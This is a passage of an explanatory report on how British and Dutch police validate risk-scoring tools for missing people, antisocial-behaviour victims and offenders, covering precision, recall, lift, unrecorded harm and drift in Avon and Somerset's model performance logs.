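The comparison also counts a medium grade as a prediction of no harm, even though medium is defined as meaning that harm is likely. An officer who gives a medium grade to someone who comes home with a sprained wrist has applied the definition correctly. But counting medium grades as predictions of harm does not improve officers' results much, because recall rises to about 94% while precision falls to 3.9%, almost the same as picking reports at random.

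### How age reverses the effect of being in care

A model could improve on the checklist if it accounted for how the same fact can indicate different levels of risk for different people. Doyle and Barnes measured the effect of each risk factor with an odds ratio. The odds of harm are the number of people harmed divided by the number unharmed, and the odds ratio is the odds for people with the factor divided by the odds for people without it. A ratio above 1 means harm is more common among people with the factor.

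For being in care, the ratio was 0.58 for everyone but 1.51 for children:

| | In care: harmed | Not in care: harmed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 236 of 10,384 (2.3%) | 671 of 44,219 (1.5%) | 1.51 |
| 18 and over | 11 of 227 (4.8%) | 2,563 of 37,851 (6.8%) | 0.70 |
| Everyone | 247 of 10,611 (2.3%) | 3,234 of 82,070 (3.9%) | 0.58 |

The reversal happens because 98% of the reports from care concerned children, and police recorded harm far less often for children than for adults. The overall ratio is therefore mostly a comparison between children in care and a group that is nearly half adults. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. (The adult ratio depends on only 11 cases of harm, so it is very uncertain.)

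The same thing happened with three other factors. Having been missing before, having a learning disability and being at risk of child sexual exploitation were each associated with less harm overall but more harm among children. Among adults under 65, a history of going missing raised the odds of harm for women and lowered them for men.

A scored questionnaire that gave everyone in care the same points would be wrong for many of them. If its points came from the overall figures, it would lower the scores of children in care, even though they come to recorded harm more often than other children. A decision tree can avoid this by splitting people by age first, and a regression can avoid it by estimating the effect of being in care separately for each age group.

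### Whether models have beaten officers

The best available test of a missing-person model gives little support to Doyle and Barnes's expectation that a random forest trained on 90,000 cases would be much more precise than officers. They did not build this model, but Barnes had already built a random forest for Durham's custody officers.

*Can harm be predicted?* (Davies and Sidebottom, 2025) covers 44,294 missing incidents from two forces in England and Wales between January 2015 and December 2021. Police recorded harm in 1,902 of them, or 4%. The researchers fitted a statistical model to some of the incidents and tested it on others. Ten variables significantly raised the risk of harm, including being older, being female, suicidal thoughts, mental health concerns and harm in an earlier missing episode. The effects again varied by age.

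The model had an AUC of 0.75, which Davies and Sidebottom call acceptable, but its recall and precision were no better than those of officers' existing grades.

A model can have an AUC of 0.75 and still perform only about as well as officers who miss most cases of harm. If the scores of harmed and unharmed people follow bell curves of the same width, a model with that AUC and a false positive rate of 13% would have a recall of about 44%. At Devon and Cornwall's base rate, its precision would be about 11%. Officers there had a recall of 41% and a precision of 10.8%.

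Comparing the AUCs directly would be unfair. Officers' grades in Devon and Cornwall have an AUC of about 0.64, partly because a three-grade scale gives tens of thousands of people the same grade. A model that gives everyone a slightly different score can raise its AUC by correctly ranking people within the medium group, even if the force would treat them all alike.

Models may not have done better partly because they cannot use much of what officers know. In Devon and Cornwall, the form had yes-or-no boxes for some risks and free text for the circumstances. Staff ticked the "suicidal" box in only 529 of the 92,681 reports, and in 57 of the 32,708 that concerned adults under 65. The true number of suicidal adults was very likely higher. Officers could probably recognise the danger from the written account, which a model that used only the boxes would not have.

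Phoenix and Francis found some evidence that officers' wider knowledge is useful. The last item on the checklist used by the force they studied covers any other factor that the officer thinks is important. When officers ticked it, the odds of a harmful outcome were more than twice as high, even after the researchers adjusted for the other factors.

*Can police data predict harm?* (Giles, O’Brien and Waring, 2026) reached a similar result with 16,454 incidents. A high grade from an officer was itself associated with harm among both children and adults. Harm in a previous episode and concern about suicide also predicted harm for both groups, and the researchers suggest police pay more attention to previous harm. But even together, the variables explained only a modest part of the variation in outcomes.

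The results were weaker when the researchers analysed 4,206 individuals instead of incidents. Among children, no variable remained significant. This could be because there were fewer cases, or because children who went missing many times had produced some of the earlier associations.

Some strong predictors are also useless to the officer who takes the first call. *Characteristics of missing incidents and risk factors for harm for older people* (Orgeta, Kidd and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,540 incidents involving people aged 65 or over, apparently from the same two-force data as Davies and Sidebottom. Among people with dementia, being missing for more than 24 hours multiplied the odds of harm by almost ten, although only 12 incidents lasted that long. This variable is reasonable in a study meant to explain harm, but in a model for first grading it would be leakage, because nobody knows how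 long an episode will last when it begins. Going missing at night roughly tripled the odds, and an officer knows the time of a report immediately.

Abertay University and Police Scotland have also been developing a structured tool that falls between a model and unaided judgement. Officers consider a fixed set of evidence-based risk factors but still decide the grade themselves. The College of Policing's *Estimation of risk for missing individuals* describes an analysis of 21,476 cases and a survey of 79 professionals. The tool would have to pass the same test against existing grades as any model.

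### Harm that police do not record

All these comparisons depend on police knowing that someone came to harm. Officers usually learn this from a short conversation after the person returns, and many people have reasons to say nothing. The charity Missing People has compared how often different sources contain evidence of harm to missing children in the UK. The figures below come from Missing People's *From what I’ve experienced, it will go bad every single time* (2026):

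| Source | Share with evidence of harm |
|---|---|
| National Crime Agency statistics, 2022–23 | 1.9% |
| Police records that forces disclosed for 2024 | 6.5% (3,173 of 49,054) |
| Councils' records of return interviews, 2024 | 6.7% (1,723 of 25,803) |
| The charity's own return interviews | 11.6% (58 of 498) |
| Calls and messages to the charity's helpline | 15.1% (30 of 199) |

A return interview is a conversation that English councils must offer a child after a missing episode, usually with someone independent of the police.

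The charity concludes that as many as one in seven missing children experience harm, and that this is probably an underestimate. The evidence for under-recording is good, but the one-in-seven figure is weak because it comes from 199 contacts with a helpline, which children in trouble are more likely to use. The charity's interviews concerned only 196 children, all in one council area and referred to a specialist service because they were at higher risk.

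The gap between the two police figures is more informative, because both should cover ordinary missing children. Police records disclosed to the charity showed more than three times as much harm as the national statistics. Different years and an incomplete set of forces may explain some of the gap. Another likely reason is that officers often enter an assault in a crime report without updating the missing-person record.

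Children may also choose not to tell the police. Only about a quarter of the 31 professionals the charity surveyed thought children usually disclose harm when they return. When asked whom a child was most likely to tell, 25 of 30 named a friend and one named the police. The reasons they gave for children staying silent included shame, fear of reprisals and fear of getting into trouble for a crime the child was forced to commit. In *Too Risky Yet Not Risky Enough*, Fox, Miles and colleagues also say that police data probably understate harm to missing children.

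The difference may be even larger for adults. Missing People's *My world was falling apart* (2022) reports that one force recorded harm in 82 of 1,148 adult missing incidents (7%). But 77% of the adults the charity asked said they had experienced harm, according to its summary of findings (Missing People, 2022). The respondents were not a random sample, and they may have counted distress that an officer would not record.

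Unrecorded harm affects precision and recall differently. Suppose police in Devon and Cornwall recorded only half of the harm that occurred. If they missed the same share in every grade, the high grade's true precision would be 22% instead of 10.8%, while recall would still be 41%. If all the unrecorded harm was in medium and low cases, perhaps because officers asked fewer questions in those cases, precision would still be 10.8% but recall would fall to 21%.

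A model trained on these records also learns to predict only the harm that gets recorded. An adult who takes an overdose and goes to hospital is likely to appear in the data as harmed, while a girl whose exploiter has told her to keep quiet is not. The model would give girls like her low scores, and a test on the same records would count those scores as correct. If an officer suspected exploitation and graded her high risk, the test would count that as a false alarm.

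### Harm that searches prevent

Police may also prevent harm. If officers grade a suicidal man as high risk, send a helicopter and find him alive on a bridge, the record shows a high grade and no harm, so this successful search counts as a mistake in the matrix.

Phoenix and Francis's figures are consistent with this. Police themselves found 61% of the people in high-risk cases, compared with 37% in the others. Suicide risk multiplied the odds of a high-risk grade by almost 18 but was not associated with a harmful outcome. Effective searches could explain the lack of association, but so could the researchers' definition of harm, which would miss an overdose that did not lead to hospital. Doyle acknowledges that nobody can know how many people police saved.

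Comparing officers with a model on old records may be biased against the officers for the same reason. When only the officers gave a case a high grade, police searched hard and may have prevented the harm, which would make the grade look wrong. When only the model would have flagged a case, police made less effort, and any harm that followed counts in the model's favour. Correcting for police action requires other methods, but this bias makes it slightly more impressive that the officers matched Davies and Sidebottom's model. More careful questioning of people with high grades could bias the result the other way.

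### What a fair contest requires

A fair comparison uses the same reports and the same information for the officer and the model. The auditor should take the officer's first risk grade and calculate the model's score from what police knew at that moment. If officers can raise the grade after finding a suicide note, the model's score should be recalculated then too. Officers should grade each case before seeing the model's score, and the model should not use their grade as an input.

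The model and the officers should also flag the same number of people. If officers grade 14% of cases as high risk, the auditor should compare those cases with the model's top 14%. A model that flags 25% will usually identify more of the people who come to harm, but so would officers if the force let them send out more search teams. The auditor can then report results at other cut-offs, in case the force's current number of searches is too high or too low.

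A high grade is supposed to identify people at risk of serious harm, so the main test should count deaths, serious injuries and sexual assaults, with minor harm in a separate table. Crime reports, hospital records and return interviews would reveal some of the harm that missing-person records leave out. The people who check these sources should not know the officer's grade or the model's score, since they may look harder for harm in cases they know were rated high-risk.

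As in any validation, the test cases should come from a later period than the training data. Separate results for people who are not in the training data are especially important because the same person can go missing repeatedly and appear in both sets. The data that Orgeta and colleagues used contained 44,313 incidents but only 19,873 people. Results for children and adults should also be separate. The test set must include enough harmful cases to compare recall reliably. With 500 such cases, a recall of 41% is accurate to within about four percentage points, so an improvement of one or two points could be due to chance.

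An auditor should then look at the cases on which the two sides disagreed. In this invented example, officers and a model each flag 140 of 1,000 missing people, and 40 of the 1,000 come to harm:

| | People | Harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both | 60 | 10 |
| Flagged by officers only | 80 | 6 |
| Flagged by the model only | 80 | 6 |
| Flagged by neither | 780 | 18 |

The model and the officers each find 16 of the 40 cases of harm. A force that searched urgently for anyone flagged by either would find 22, but it would have to make 80 more urgent searches. To show that the gain comes from the model rather than from the extra searches, the auditor would have to ask officers to choose 80 more people themselves and see whether they also found six more cases.

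Davies and Sidebottom suggest that a validated model could complement officers' decisions, which is more plausible than replacing them. It would be most useful if it corrected a known weakness, such as officers' tendency to miss many of the children who come to harm or to overlook harm in earlier episodes. A force could test this cheaply by calculating scores for a year without showing them to anyone, then counting the people who came to serious harm and were flagged only by the model.

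## Validating tools for antisocial behaviour

British police forces and councils also grade the victims of antisocial behaviour, usually with a scored questionnaire. Avon and Somerset Police has released performance logs for its own antisocial behaviour model, but no published study seems to have tracked what happened to people after a British questionnaire or model scored them. The closest evidence comes from a survey of callers in England and Wales and from Dutch research on repeat victims of crime.

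### Five outcomes a tool might predict

West Yorkshire Police's *Anti-Social Behaviour* (2023), a force policy, lists hotspots, repeat locations, victims and offenders as separate things to manage. An auditor also needs to separate victims from callers, and repeated incidents from serious harm:

| Prediction | Outcome label | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat victim | The same person suffers another incident | Support, or action on the cause |
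| Serious harm to a victim | Injury, suicide attempt or death linked to the behaviour | Urgent protection |
| Persistent perpetrator | Police link the same person to more incidents | Warning, injunction or support |
| Repeat caller | The same person calls again | One named officer for the case |
| Busy location | More reports about the same place | Patrols or changes to the site |

On a hypothetical street, a retired man calls the police 14 times in a year about footballs hitting his fence. Teenagers shout abuse at his disabled neighbour every week, but she calls only once because she is afraid of them. Forty other people make 60 calls about drinkers outside a shop. A model that predicts repeat callers would rank the man near the top and his neighbour near the bottom, and a location model would send officers to the shop. Both predictions could be correct, yet the woman in most danger would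 get no visit. A good model of serious harm might identify her but would not help in planning patrols.

### How police and councils score victims

In 2010 the police inspectorate found that only 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales could effectively identify callers who were both vulnerable and repeat victims. The Home Office's *Focus on the victim* (2012) describes how eight forces, including Avon and Somerset, tried new ways of assessing callers from January to July 2011. The form used in Cambridgeshire had nine scored questions. The right-hand column gives the points for an invented woman in a dispute with her neighbour:

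| Question | Possible points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you have problems? | 0, 3 or 5 | 5 (frequently) |
| Are they more frequent or getting worse? | 0 or 2 | 2 (yes) |
| Do you know the offenders? | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 (well) |
| Is anyone being targeted? | 0, 1, 2 or 3 | 3 (she is) |
| Is it linked to faith, ethnicity, disability or similar? | 0 or 3 | 0 (no) |
| Do the offenders have a history of harassment? | 0, 2, 3 or 5 | 5 (harassing her now) |
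| How has it affected you? | 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 4 (distressed) |
| Do you have anyone to support you? | 0, 1 or 3 | 1 (a few people) |
| Does anything else increase your risk? | 0 or 3 | 0 (no) |

Her total is 22 out of 32. A score of 12 to 23 is medium risk and 24 or more is high, so she would move up to high risk if she told the officer that the dispute had affected her health. Someone targeted by a stranger for the first time can score at most 23, which is still medium risk, however badly it has affected them. Officers also record their own assessment, which gives them a chance to correct such a result.

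The grade determines how police respond. In Cambridgeshire, police did not have to attend a call graded standard. For a high-risk victim, officers had to tell an inspector before leaving the scene, enter the case within 24 hours on a system shared with the council and a housing association, and hold a joint case conference within 72 hours.

Mansfield District Council's *ASB and Hate Crime Risk Assessment* has 14 similar questions but assigns them different points. For example, current harassment scores 6 instead of 5, and harm to physical health and harm to mental health score 3 each. The most urgent responses include alarms, CCTV and an emergency injunction. Neither form comes with a calculation from past cases to justify its points.

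Avon and Somerset's call handlers had 18 questions, but the answer to one could be enough to class a caller as vulnerable. The force did so automatically if the caller or their family had suffered repeat incidents. Other areas had stricter criteria for repeat victims. Cambridgeshire gave priority to people with three incidents in 30 days and South Wales required three reports in three months, so someone who called in January, May and September would meet neither test.

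The eight forces evaluated their own trials, mostly by asking staff and callers what they thought. Several had to adjust their thresholds so that cases graded high "genuinely were", and some saw a risk that staff would class every victim as vulnerable just in case. *Reflections on risk, anti-social behaviour and vulnerable/repeat victims* (Donoghue, 2013) also found evidence that some forces had become highly risk-averse, but argued that assessments let agencies identify high-risk victims quickly and clearly. Those grades can still be wrong, and a force can find out only by following up people in every grade.

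The Home Office's *The predictors of police demand* (2026) reviewed 62 British papers containing 1,114 analyses of how factors such as deprivation relate to demand on the police. It rated the evidence for each factor by the number of analyses. The review could help someone choose questions for a risk-assessment form, but it does not test the risk grades the form produces.

### Leicestershire's compulsory assessment

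Leicestershire Police made its victim assessment compulsory in June 2018, after finding that 180 reports from the previous few months did not have one. The College of Policing's *Case management system for recognising risk in anti-social behaviour offences* (2025) describes the scheme. Officers assess each victim separately, even when several live in the same household. They ask about the frequency and impact of the behaviour, the person's vulnerabilities, any support already in place and whether someone is being targeted. Each assessment gives a low, medium or high grade.

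A first report with no linked incidents normally stays on a different system, where officers make a more general risk assessment. Any test of the questionnaire would therefore mostly cover people with repeated problems, and its results might not apply to first-time callers.

In 2020 the force added two questions, about whether the person was a repeat victim and whether they were vulnerable. Officers could answer yes, no or unknown. A case review then found that a lead officer had left the vulnerability answer as "unknown", and concluded that this must not happen again. The system now emails the officer after 4, 7, 10 and 14 days, and then weekly, until they answer. An officer who answers yes must also write an explanation. The force also added a question about safeguarding, and in 2021 it extended the assessments to perpetrators.

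These changes should reduce unanswered questions, but they may also lead to false answers. Answering "no" is now the only way to avoid both reminders and extra writing, so a busy officer has a reason to choose it. An auditor could compare the share of "no" answers before and after the change, then check a sample of those answers against health and social care records.

In 2017, 358 of Leicestershire's 4,382 cases (8%) had no risk assessment. The average number missing at any one time is now 12.4. The first figure is a yearly total and the second a snapshot, so they are not directly comparable, but completion has probably improved. The College labels the practice "untested", and a complete form can still give the wrong grade.

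### What the Cardiff survey found

The largest British evidence on victims comes from *Personal, Situational and Incidental Vulnerabilities to ASB Harm* (Innes and Innes, 2013), a Cardiff University study for the police inspectorate. Its survey covered 9,311 people who called the police about antisocial behaviour in September 2011. The study followed the Universities' Police Science Institute's *Re-thinking the Policing of Anti-social Behaviour* (2010), which used a survey of 5,699 victims.

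Innes and Innes counted callers as vulnerable if they met at least one of four criteria: someone in the household had a long-term illness or disability (43% of callers), the behaviour targeted them, their family or their group (40%), prejudice seemed to motivate it (12%), or it had a total effect on their daily life (10%). Two-thirds of callers met this definition. Just over half (52%) had called at least three times in a year, and 17% had called at least ten times.

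Vulnerability in this sense poorly predicts who calls often. Among vulnerable callers, 56% had called three or more times, compared with 44% of the others. Flagging every vulnerable caller would flag 66% of all callers and find 71% of the repeat callers, which is little better than choosing the same number of people at random.

Innes and Innes write that over half of all callers were both vulnerable and repeat victims, but their percentages imply about 37%. Even that is more callers than a police force can treat as urgent.

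The survey describes callers but does not test any prediction, because interviewers asked about vulnerability and past calls at the same time and nobody recorded what happened to callers afterwards. It also over-represents frequent callers. Someone who calls every month is certain to appear in September's records, while someone who calls once a year has about a one in 12 chance. So the 52% is a fair estimate for people who call in a given month but too high for everyone who calls in a year.

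### Dutch tests of repeat victimisation

Dutch researchers have validated a model of repeat victimisation, though for crime rather than antisocial behaviour. *Assessing the predictive validity of a risk assessment instrument for repeat victimization* (Raaijmakers, Geurts and colleagues, 2022) used police records from 2010 to 2017 on 68,229 victims, fitting logistic regressions to 34,224 of them and testing the models on the other 34,005. Victims who had past contact with the police, whether as a victim, suspect or witness, were at higher risk.

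On the test set, the model correctly classified a majority of repeat victims and a majority of the others at various thresholds. Raaijmakers and colleagues call its validity "moderate to acceptable", with considerable room for improvement. Classifying a majority of both groups correctly is a weak standard. If 11.5% of victims become victims again, a model with a recall of 51% and a false positive rate of 49% would meet it, but only 12% of the victims it flagged would become victims again (its precision). With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 30%, precision would be 23%. Both halves of the data came from the same sample, so this was an internal validation.

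*Assessing the Risk of Repeat Victimization Using Structured and Unstructured Police Information* (Geurts, Raaijmakers and colleagues, 2021) had already tried adding words from officers' written records, using data on 116,680 victims. It also reports that the models could classify a majority of both groups correctly. Written records may be even more useful for antisocial behaviour, where the caller's account contains much of what matters.

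Another Dutch study tested a checklist that officers complete for every victim. Five boxes record whether the victim is under 18, has suffered considerable harm, depends on the offender, is the victim of a hate crime, or is the victim of a high-risk crime such as stalking. Officers can tick a sixth box if they think the risk is high. One tick is enough to officially classify the victim as vulnerable.

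*The relation between the individual assessment of victims by Dutch police and repeat victimization* (Geurts, Delsing and colleagues, 2022) followed 146,585 victims for a year. Officers had used a checklist to class 30.8% of them as vulnerable. Police recorded 13.7% of this group as victims again (the checklist's precision), compared with 11.5% of all victims. The group included about 37% of the recorded repeat victims (the checklist's recall), whereas picking the same number of people at random would have included 31%.

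Two of the boxes meant to indicate higher risk went with lower risk. With the other factors held constant, being under 18 was associated with 36% lower odds of becoming a victim again, and considerable harm with 7% lower odds. A high-risk crime was associated with 62% higher odds, and the officer's own judgement with 45% higher odds.

Geurts, Delsing and colleagues conclude that the assessment is valuable for identifying vulnerable victims. That conclusion is too generous if the aim is to predict repeat victimisation, because even small differences are statistically significant in a sample this large. But the checklist has other purposes under EU law, including protecting victims from intimidation and retaliation, and an injured child may need help even if they are never victimised again.

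### Why reports are a poor measure of antisocial behaviour

Reports of antisocial behaviour depend on people's willingness to complain. According to British Crime Survey estimates that Innes and Innes cite, people report less than a third of antisocial behaviour. Among the callers in their own survey, 22% of women and 12% of men had at some point kept quiet for fear of intimidation or other repercussions. One in ten of the vulnerable people who had called at least ten times said they would not report the same problem again, compared with 6% of callers who were neither vulnerable nor repeat victims. In police data, a victim who gives up reporting or moves house to escape a neighbour looks the same as one whose problem has stopped.

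Antisocial behaviour also overlaps with crime. If a neighbour threatens someone twice, an officer might record the first threat as antisocial behaviour and the second as a public order offence. A model that had predicted more antisocial behaviour would then appear to have raised a false alarm. The categories also change. In April 2011, police forces in England and Wales replaced 14 types of antisocial behaviour with three: personal, nuisance and environmental.

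One loud party may lead to nine calls from six homes. Two feuding neighbours may each report the other, which makes each of them both a victim and a perpetrator. An auditor has to link these reports without losing the pattern. Suffolk Constabulary's *Anti-Social Behaviour Policy* says that several high-profile cases show the danger of seeing incidents in isolation.

Police and victims often classify the same incident differently. Innes and Innes found that police had recorded as personal 43% of the incidents that callers considered personally targeted, with forces ranging from 9% in Avon and Somerset to 93% in Greater Manchester (137 of 148). These figures measure only recall, and Greater Manchester's was high partly because it classed more than 60% of all incidents as personal. The definitions also differed, since police could count an incident as personal if it affected an individual, even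 if nobody had targeted them.

Avon and Somerset's low figure could affect its vulnerability score, which staff later said was partly based on personal antisocial behaviour. If officers were still categorising incidents as they had in 2011, most incidents that victims saw as personal would not have counted towards the score. Yet in 2012 the inspectorate rated the force as one of only three that were good at identifying vulnerable callers. These findings may both be right, because inspectors were judging the force's systems for spotting vulnerability rather than how officers categorised incidents.

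### A validation using 10,000 reports

Suppose a police force wants to test a questionnaire on 10,000 reports of antisocial behaviour from one year. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor first reduces the 10,000 reports to one for each of the 5,000 victims, using each victim's first report of the year. The questionnaire score and the number of earlier reports must be as they stood on that day. One neighbour's behaviour may determine what happens to every victim in a dispute, so the auditor groups those victims when calculating margins of error. If the force were fitting a new model, each dispute would have to go entirely into either the training set or the test set.

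The auditor next defines two outcomes and follows everyone for 12 months. The first outcome is at least three more reports of antisocial behaviour or a related crime. The second is serious harm, meaning an injury, suicide attempt or death linked to the behaviour. The auditor looks for both in police, council, housing and hospital records, without knowing anyone's score. Of the 5,000 people, 1,000 make at least three more reports and 100 come to serious harm.

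Some of the other 4,000 will have suffered further antisocial behaviour without telling the police, so the auditor interviews a random 400 of them. Sixty say the behaviour continued but they stopped reporting it. This suggests that about 600 of the 4,000 were repeat victims, and that the records miss three in eight of the estimated 1,600 in total.

The auditor then checks whether the grade depends on who gives it. Two trained officers separately assess the same 200 victims from the same recorded interviews:

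| | Officer B: high | Officer B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A: high | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Officer A: not high | 12 | 148 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 166 cases, or 83%. Much of this could be chance, since most victims are not high risk. If the officers gave out the same numbers of high grades at random, they would agree 71% of the time (20% × 15% + 80% × 85%). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

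Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.71) ÷ (1 − 0.71) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Of the 52 people whom at least one officer graded high, only 18 got that grade from both. The force should find out which questions the officers answered differently, then rewrite those questions or improve the training. High agreement would not prove the grades right, because both officers could make the same mistake.

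Finally, the auditor compares the questionnaire with a simple rule: flag anyone who made three or more reports in the previous 12 months. The rule flags 800 people, so the auditor compares them with the 800 who have the highest questionnaire scores:

| Method | Made three more reports | Precision | Recall | Came to serious harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three earlier reports | 480 | 60% | 48% | 28 | 3.5% | 28% |
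| Questionnaire | 360 | 45% | 36% | 40 | 5% | 40% |
| Random choice | 160 | 20% | 16% | 16 | 2% | 16% |

The counting rule is clearly better at finding people who will keep reporting. If that is all the force wants, it does not need the questionnaire. The questionnaire seems better at finding people who will come to serious harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Suppose both methods found the same 16 of these people, the questionnaire alone found another 24, and the rule alone found another 12. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 15. The force would need data from more years, or from other forces, to be reasonably sure.

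The questionnaire also takes 20 minutes to complete, so 5,000 assessments would take about 1,670 hours, or nearly 140 hours for each of the 12 additional people found. Counting earlier reports by computer takes almost no staff time. The force may still think the interviews worthwhile if officers can protect those people, and they may help victims in other ways. The auditor could also read the files of the 24 people whom only the questionnaire found, see which answers raised their scores, and test a shorter form on new cases.

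## Reading performance records over time

A validation measures a model's accuracy once, but police may use the model for years while recording rules, staffing and crime change. To find out whether the model still works, a force needs a performance log, a dated series of measures such as precision and recall. Avon and Somerset Police has released such logs for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024.

### What Avon and Somerset released

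The force disclosed more than 36,000 performance scores in response to information requests from Wilding and Burgess. Each score describes a model rather than a person. For example, one score could be the burglary model's precision on one date. The 13 models include ones for missing people, antisocial behaviour, and who is most likely to commit a crime or become a victim of one.

The large number of scores suggests that software produced them. The Bristol Cable's opinion article *Cops need to come clean on predictive policing of 250,000 people* (2020) reports that the force reviewed its models' accuracy every quarter, according to its business intelligence manager, Jonathan Dowey. Reviewing 13 models every quarter for eight years would make 416 reviews, with about 87 scores in each. A weekly automatic audit that scored each model on seven measures would produce a similar total over the same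 period.

The journalists gave the scores and some background documents to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision and that some appeared to show "genuinely poor predictive performance". Measures for various models also shifted sharply, which Eticas called "not typical of well-governed models in operational use".

The dataset doesn't appear to be online, so outsiders cannot check these findings. Independent checking matters more than usual here because Liberty Investigates, which published the findings jointly with WIRED, belongs to the campaign group Liberty. Liberty supports John Pegram's legal challenge to the force. Eticas is a separate firm, but the journalists chose which of its findings to report.

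Specific performance figures are public for only two models, the burglary model and the one behind the Offender Management App. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the missing-person model does better than a list of the people who have gone missing most often, or whether the antisocial behaviour model does better than a count of earlier reports.

Another requester could ask for the same file, and the force would find it hard to justify refusing it after already releasing it once. The request should also cover the definition of each measure, the threshold, the number of people each score is based on, and the dates when each model was in use. Without these, a second reader would find a low or unstable result as hard to explain as the first reader did.

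### The burglary model and the static file

The worst published result is for a model meant to predict who would commit burglary. According to the police data, its precision was below 10% for more than three years.

The force told Wilding and Burgess that it never deployed the model and that an automated audit kept running on a "static file". This is plausible, since automated jobs often keep running after the projects they were set up for have ended. But in 2020 The Bristol Cable listed burglary among the offences for which the force's software was scoring people. The article may describe a different burglary model, or one still in testing, so it doesn't disprove the force's account.

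If the account is true, the log may be a poor measure of how well the burglary model worked. Suppose the static file lists 100 people the model flagged in January 2019, and 15 of them commit a burglary that year. An audit that kept checking the same 100 people against the latest 12 months of crime would start with a precision of 15%. By 2021 some of them would have gone to prison, moved away or stopped offending, and precision might be 8%. Much of that fall would be due to the list's age, and a model that scored people afresh each month might have done better.

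If the file contained the outcomes as well as the flags, the audit would have produced the same precision every time. An auditor with the full log could tell whether the file included outcomes by checking whether the precision ever changed.

The episode reflects worse on the monitoring than on the model. More than three years of low scores would have spanned at least 12 quarterly reviews. Either staff did not look at the burglary results, or they looked and let a pointless audit continue. Avon and Somerset Police promises regular monitoring only for deployed models, so staff may have had a good reason to ignore this one. In that case, they should have marked it as unused in the log.

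A more serious problem is that the audit software apparently gave no warning when its input stopped changing. The same fault in a live model could leave officers working from old scores while new entries kept appearing in the log. An auditor should therefore check every model in the release for a file that has stopped changing, including models with good results.

The force's explanation also limits what can be concluded from Eticas's general finding that "most of these models" had low precision. The force says it chose not to deploy "some" of the models it developed, but does not list them. If several of the 13 were never used, the finding may not be true of the models officers relied on.

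### When low precision still beats chance

A precision below 10% could be very good or very bad, depending on how common burglary is among the people scored. Auditors can compare the two with a measure called lift:

Lift = precision ÷ base rate

A lift of 1 means the model does no better than picking people at random. The base rate for the burglary model is not public, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the force scores 250,000 people, of whom 1,250 (0.5%) commit a recorded burglary in the next year. If the model flags 1,000 people with a precision of 9%, it finds 90 burglars. A random 1,000 would include about five, so the lift is 90 / 5 = 18.

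Now suppose the force scores only 2,000 people with a history of burglary, and 300 of them (15%) commit another burglary. A precision of 9% then gives a lift of 0.6, so the force would do better to pick people at random.

Precision alone can also rank two models in the wrong order. In 2013, a third of the high-risk forecasts by Durham's custody tool, HART, were right, and serious offences followed in 12% of all cases, so its lift was 2.8. The Ministry of Justice's model of serious violence was right about only 18% of the men it flagged, but its lift was about 4 because the base rate was 4.5%. However, lift cannot exceed 1 divided by the base rate, so even a perfect version of HART could not have scored above 8.4.

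Whether a flag is acceptable depends on what the police do with it, not only on whether the model beats chance. In the invented example with a lift of 18, 910 of the 1,000 flagged people would not commit a recorded burglary, or about ten for each one who would. The force might reasonably accept that many false flags if an analyst reads each person's file, but they would be much harder to justify if an officer visits each person's home.

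Chance is also a weak standard because no force picks suspects at random. Officers already know many of the area's persistent burglars, and a simple count of each person's burglaries over the past year might find as many of the 90 as the model did. A force should compare the model with both the officers' own picks and this count before attributing the whole lift to the model.

### The Offender Management App

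The published results for the Offender Management App look quite different. According to Wilding and Burgess, audit data that the force provided in July 2025 indicate that the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend. These are a recall of 33% and a precision of 75%. For every 900 people who offend, the counts would be:

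| | Offended | Did not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 600 | not published | not published |
| Total | 900 | not published | not published |

The model misses 600 people who offend and wrongly flags 100 who do not. The real numbers may be much larger or smaller, but they should be in the same proportions.

The missing cell of the table matters a great deal. The app was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people, but it does not score people whom police have not linked to an offence in the past two years, and the number it does score is not public. The same 900 offenders and 400 flags would have very different meanings in two invented populations:

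| People scored | Base rate | Lift | False positive rate | Unflagged people who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 1.7 | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 8.3 | 1.1% | 6.3% |

An officer who treated an unflagged person as safe would be wrong more than a third of the time in the smaller population and about one time in 16 in the larger one.

A recall of one in three may only reflect how many people a team can supervise, so it isn't necessarily a fault. But it would be a serious weakness if officers used a low score as a reason to leave someone alone.

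True recall could also be lower than the reported figure, because people without a score can still offend, and the published figures do not show whether the audit counted those who did. If another 600 people without scores offended in the same period, the model would have flagged 300 of 1,500 offenders, a recall of 20%. The force would need to report recall both among scored people, which measures the model, and among all offenders, which measures how much of the problem the app covers.

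The precision of 75% is high for a police model, but it may reflect the outcome label more than the model. HART's high-risk forecasts were right 34% of the time when only serious offences counted and 88% of the time when any offence did. If the app's audit counts any offence, 75% would be unremarkable for people with long records. If it counts only serious violence, the same figure would be so far above other published results that an auditor should look for a mistake.

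### Why the measures change

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in how they relate to the outcome, that alters a model's performance. If police begin linking suspects to crimes earlier in an investigation, more people will have high scores. If a local drug market collapses, drug offences may become a weaker predictor of violence than they were when the developers fitted the model. A lockdown can reduce burglary almost immediately because fewer homes are empty.

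Drift is often gradual, so an auditor who sees a sharp shift should also check whether someone replaced the model, changed the threshold or broke a data feed. Avon and Somerset Police, for example, stopped using SPSS Modeler in June 2024. If the force rebuilt any models in other software, an auditor should expect a break in their performance records at the rebuild and treat the results before and after it as coming from different models.

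Scores based on few people can also shift sharply by chance. If a model flags 20 people a month and its true precision stays at 30%, the monthly figure will still range from about 10% to 50%. The published account of Eticas's review does not include the number of people each score was based on, so it is unclear how many of the shifts were real.

These patterns are the ones an auditor is most likely to meet in a log:

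| Pattern | Likely causes | Next checks |
|---|---|---|
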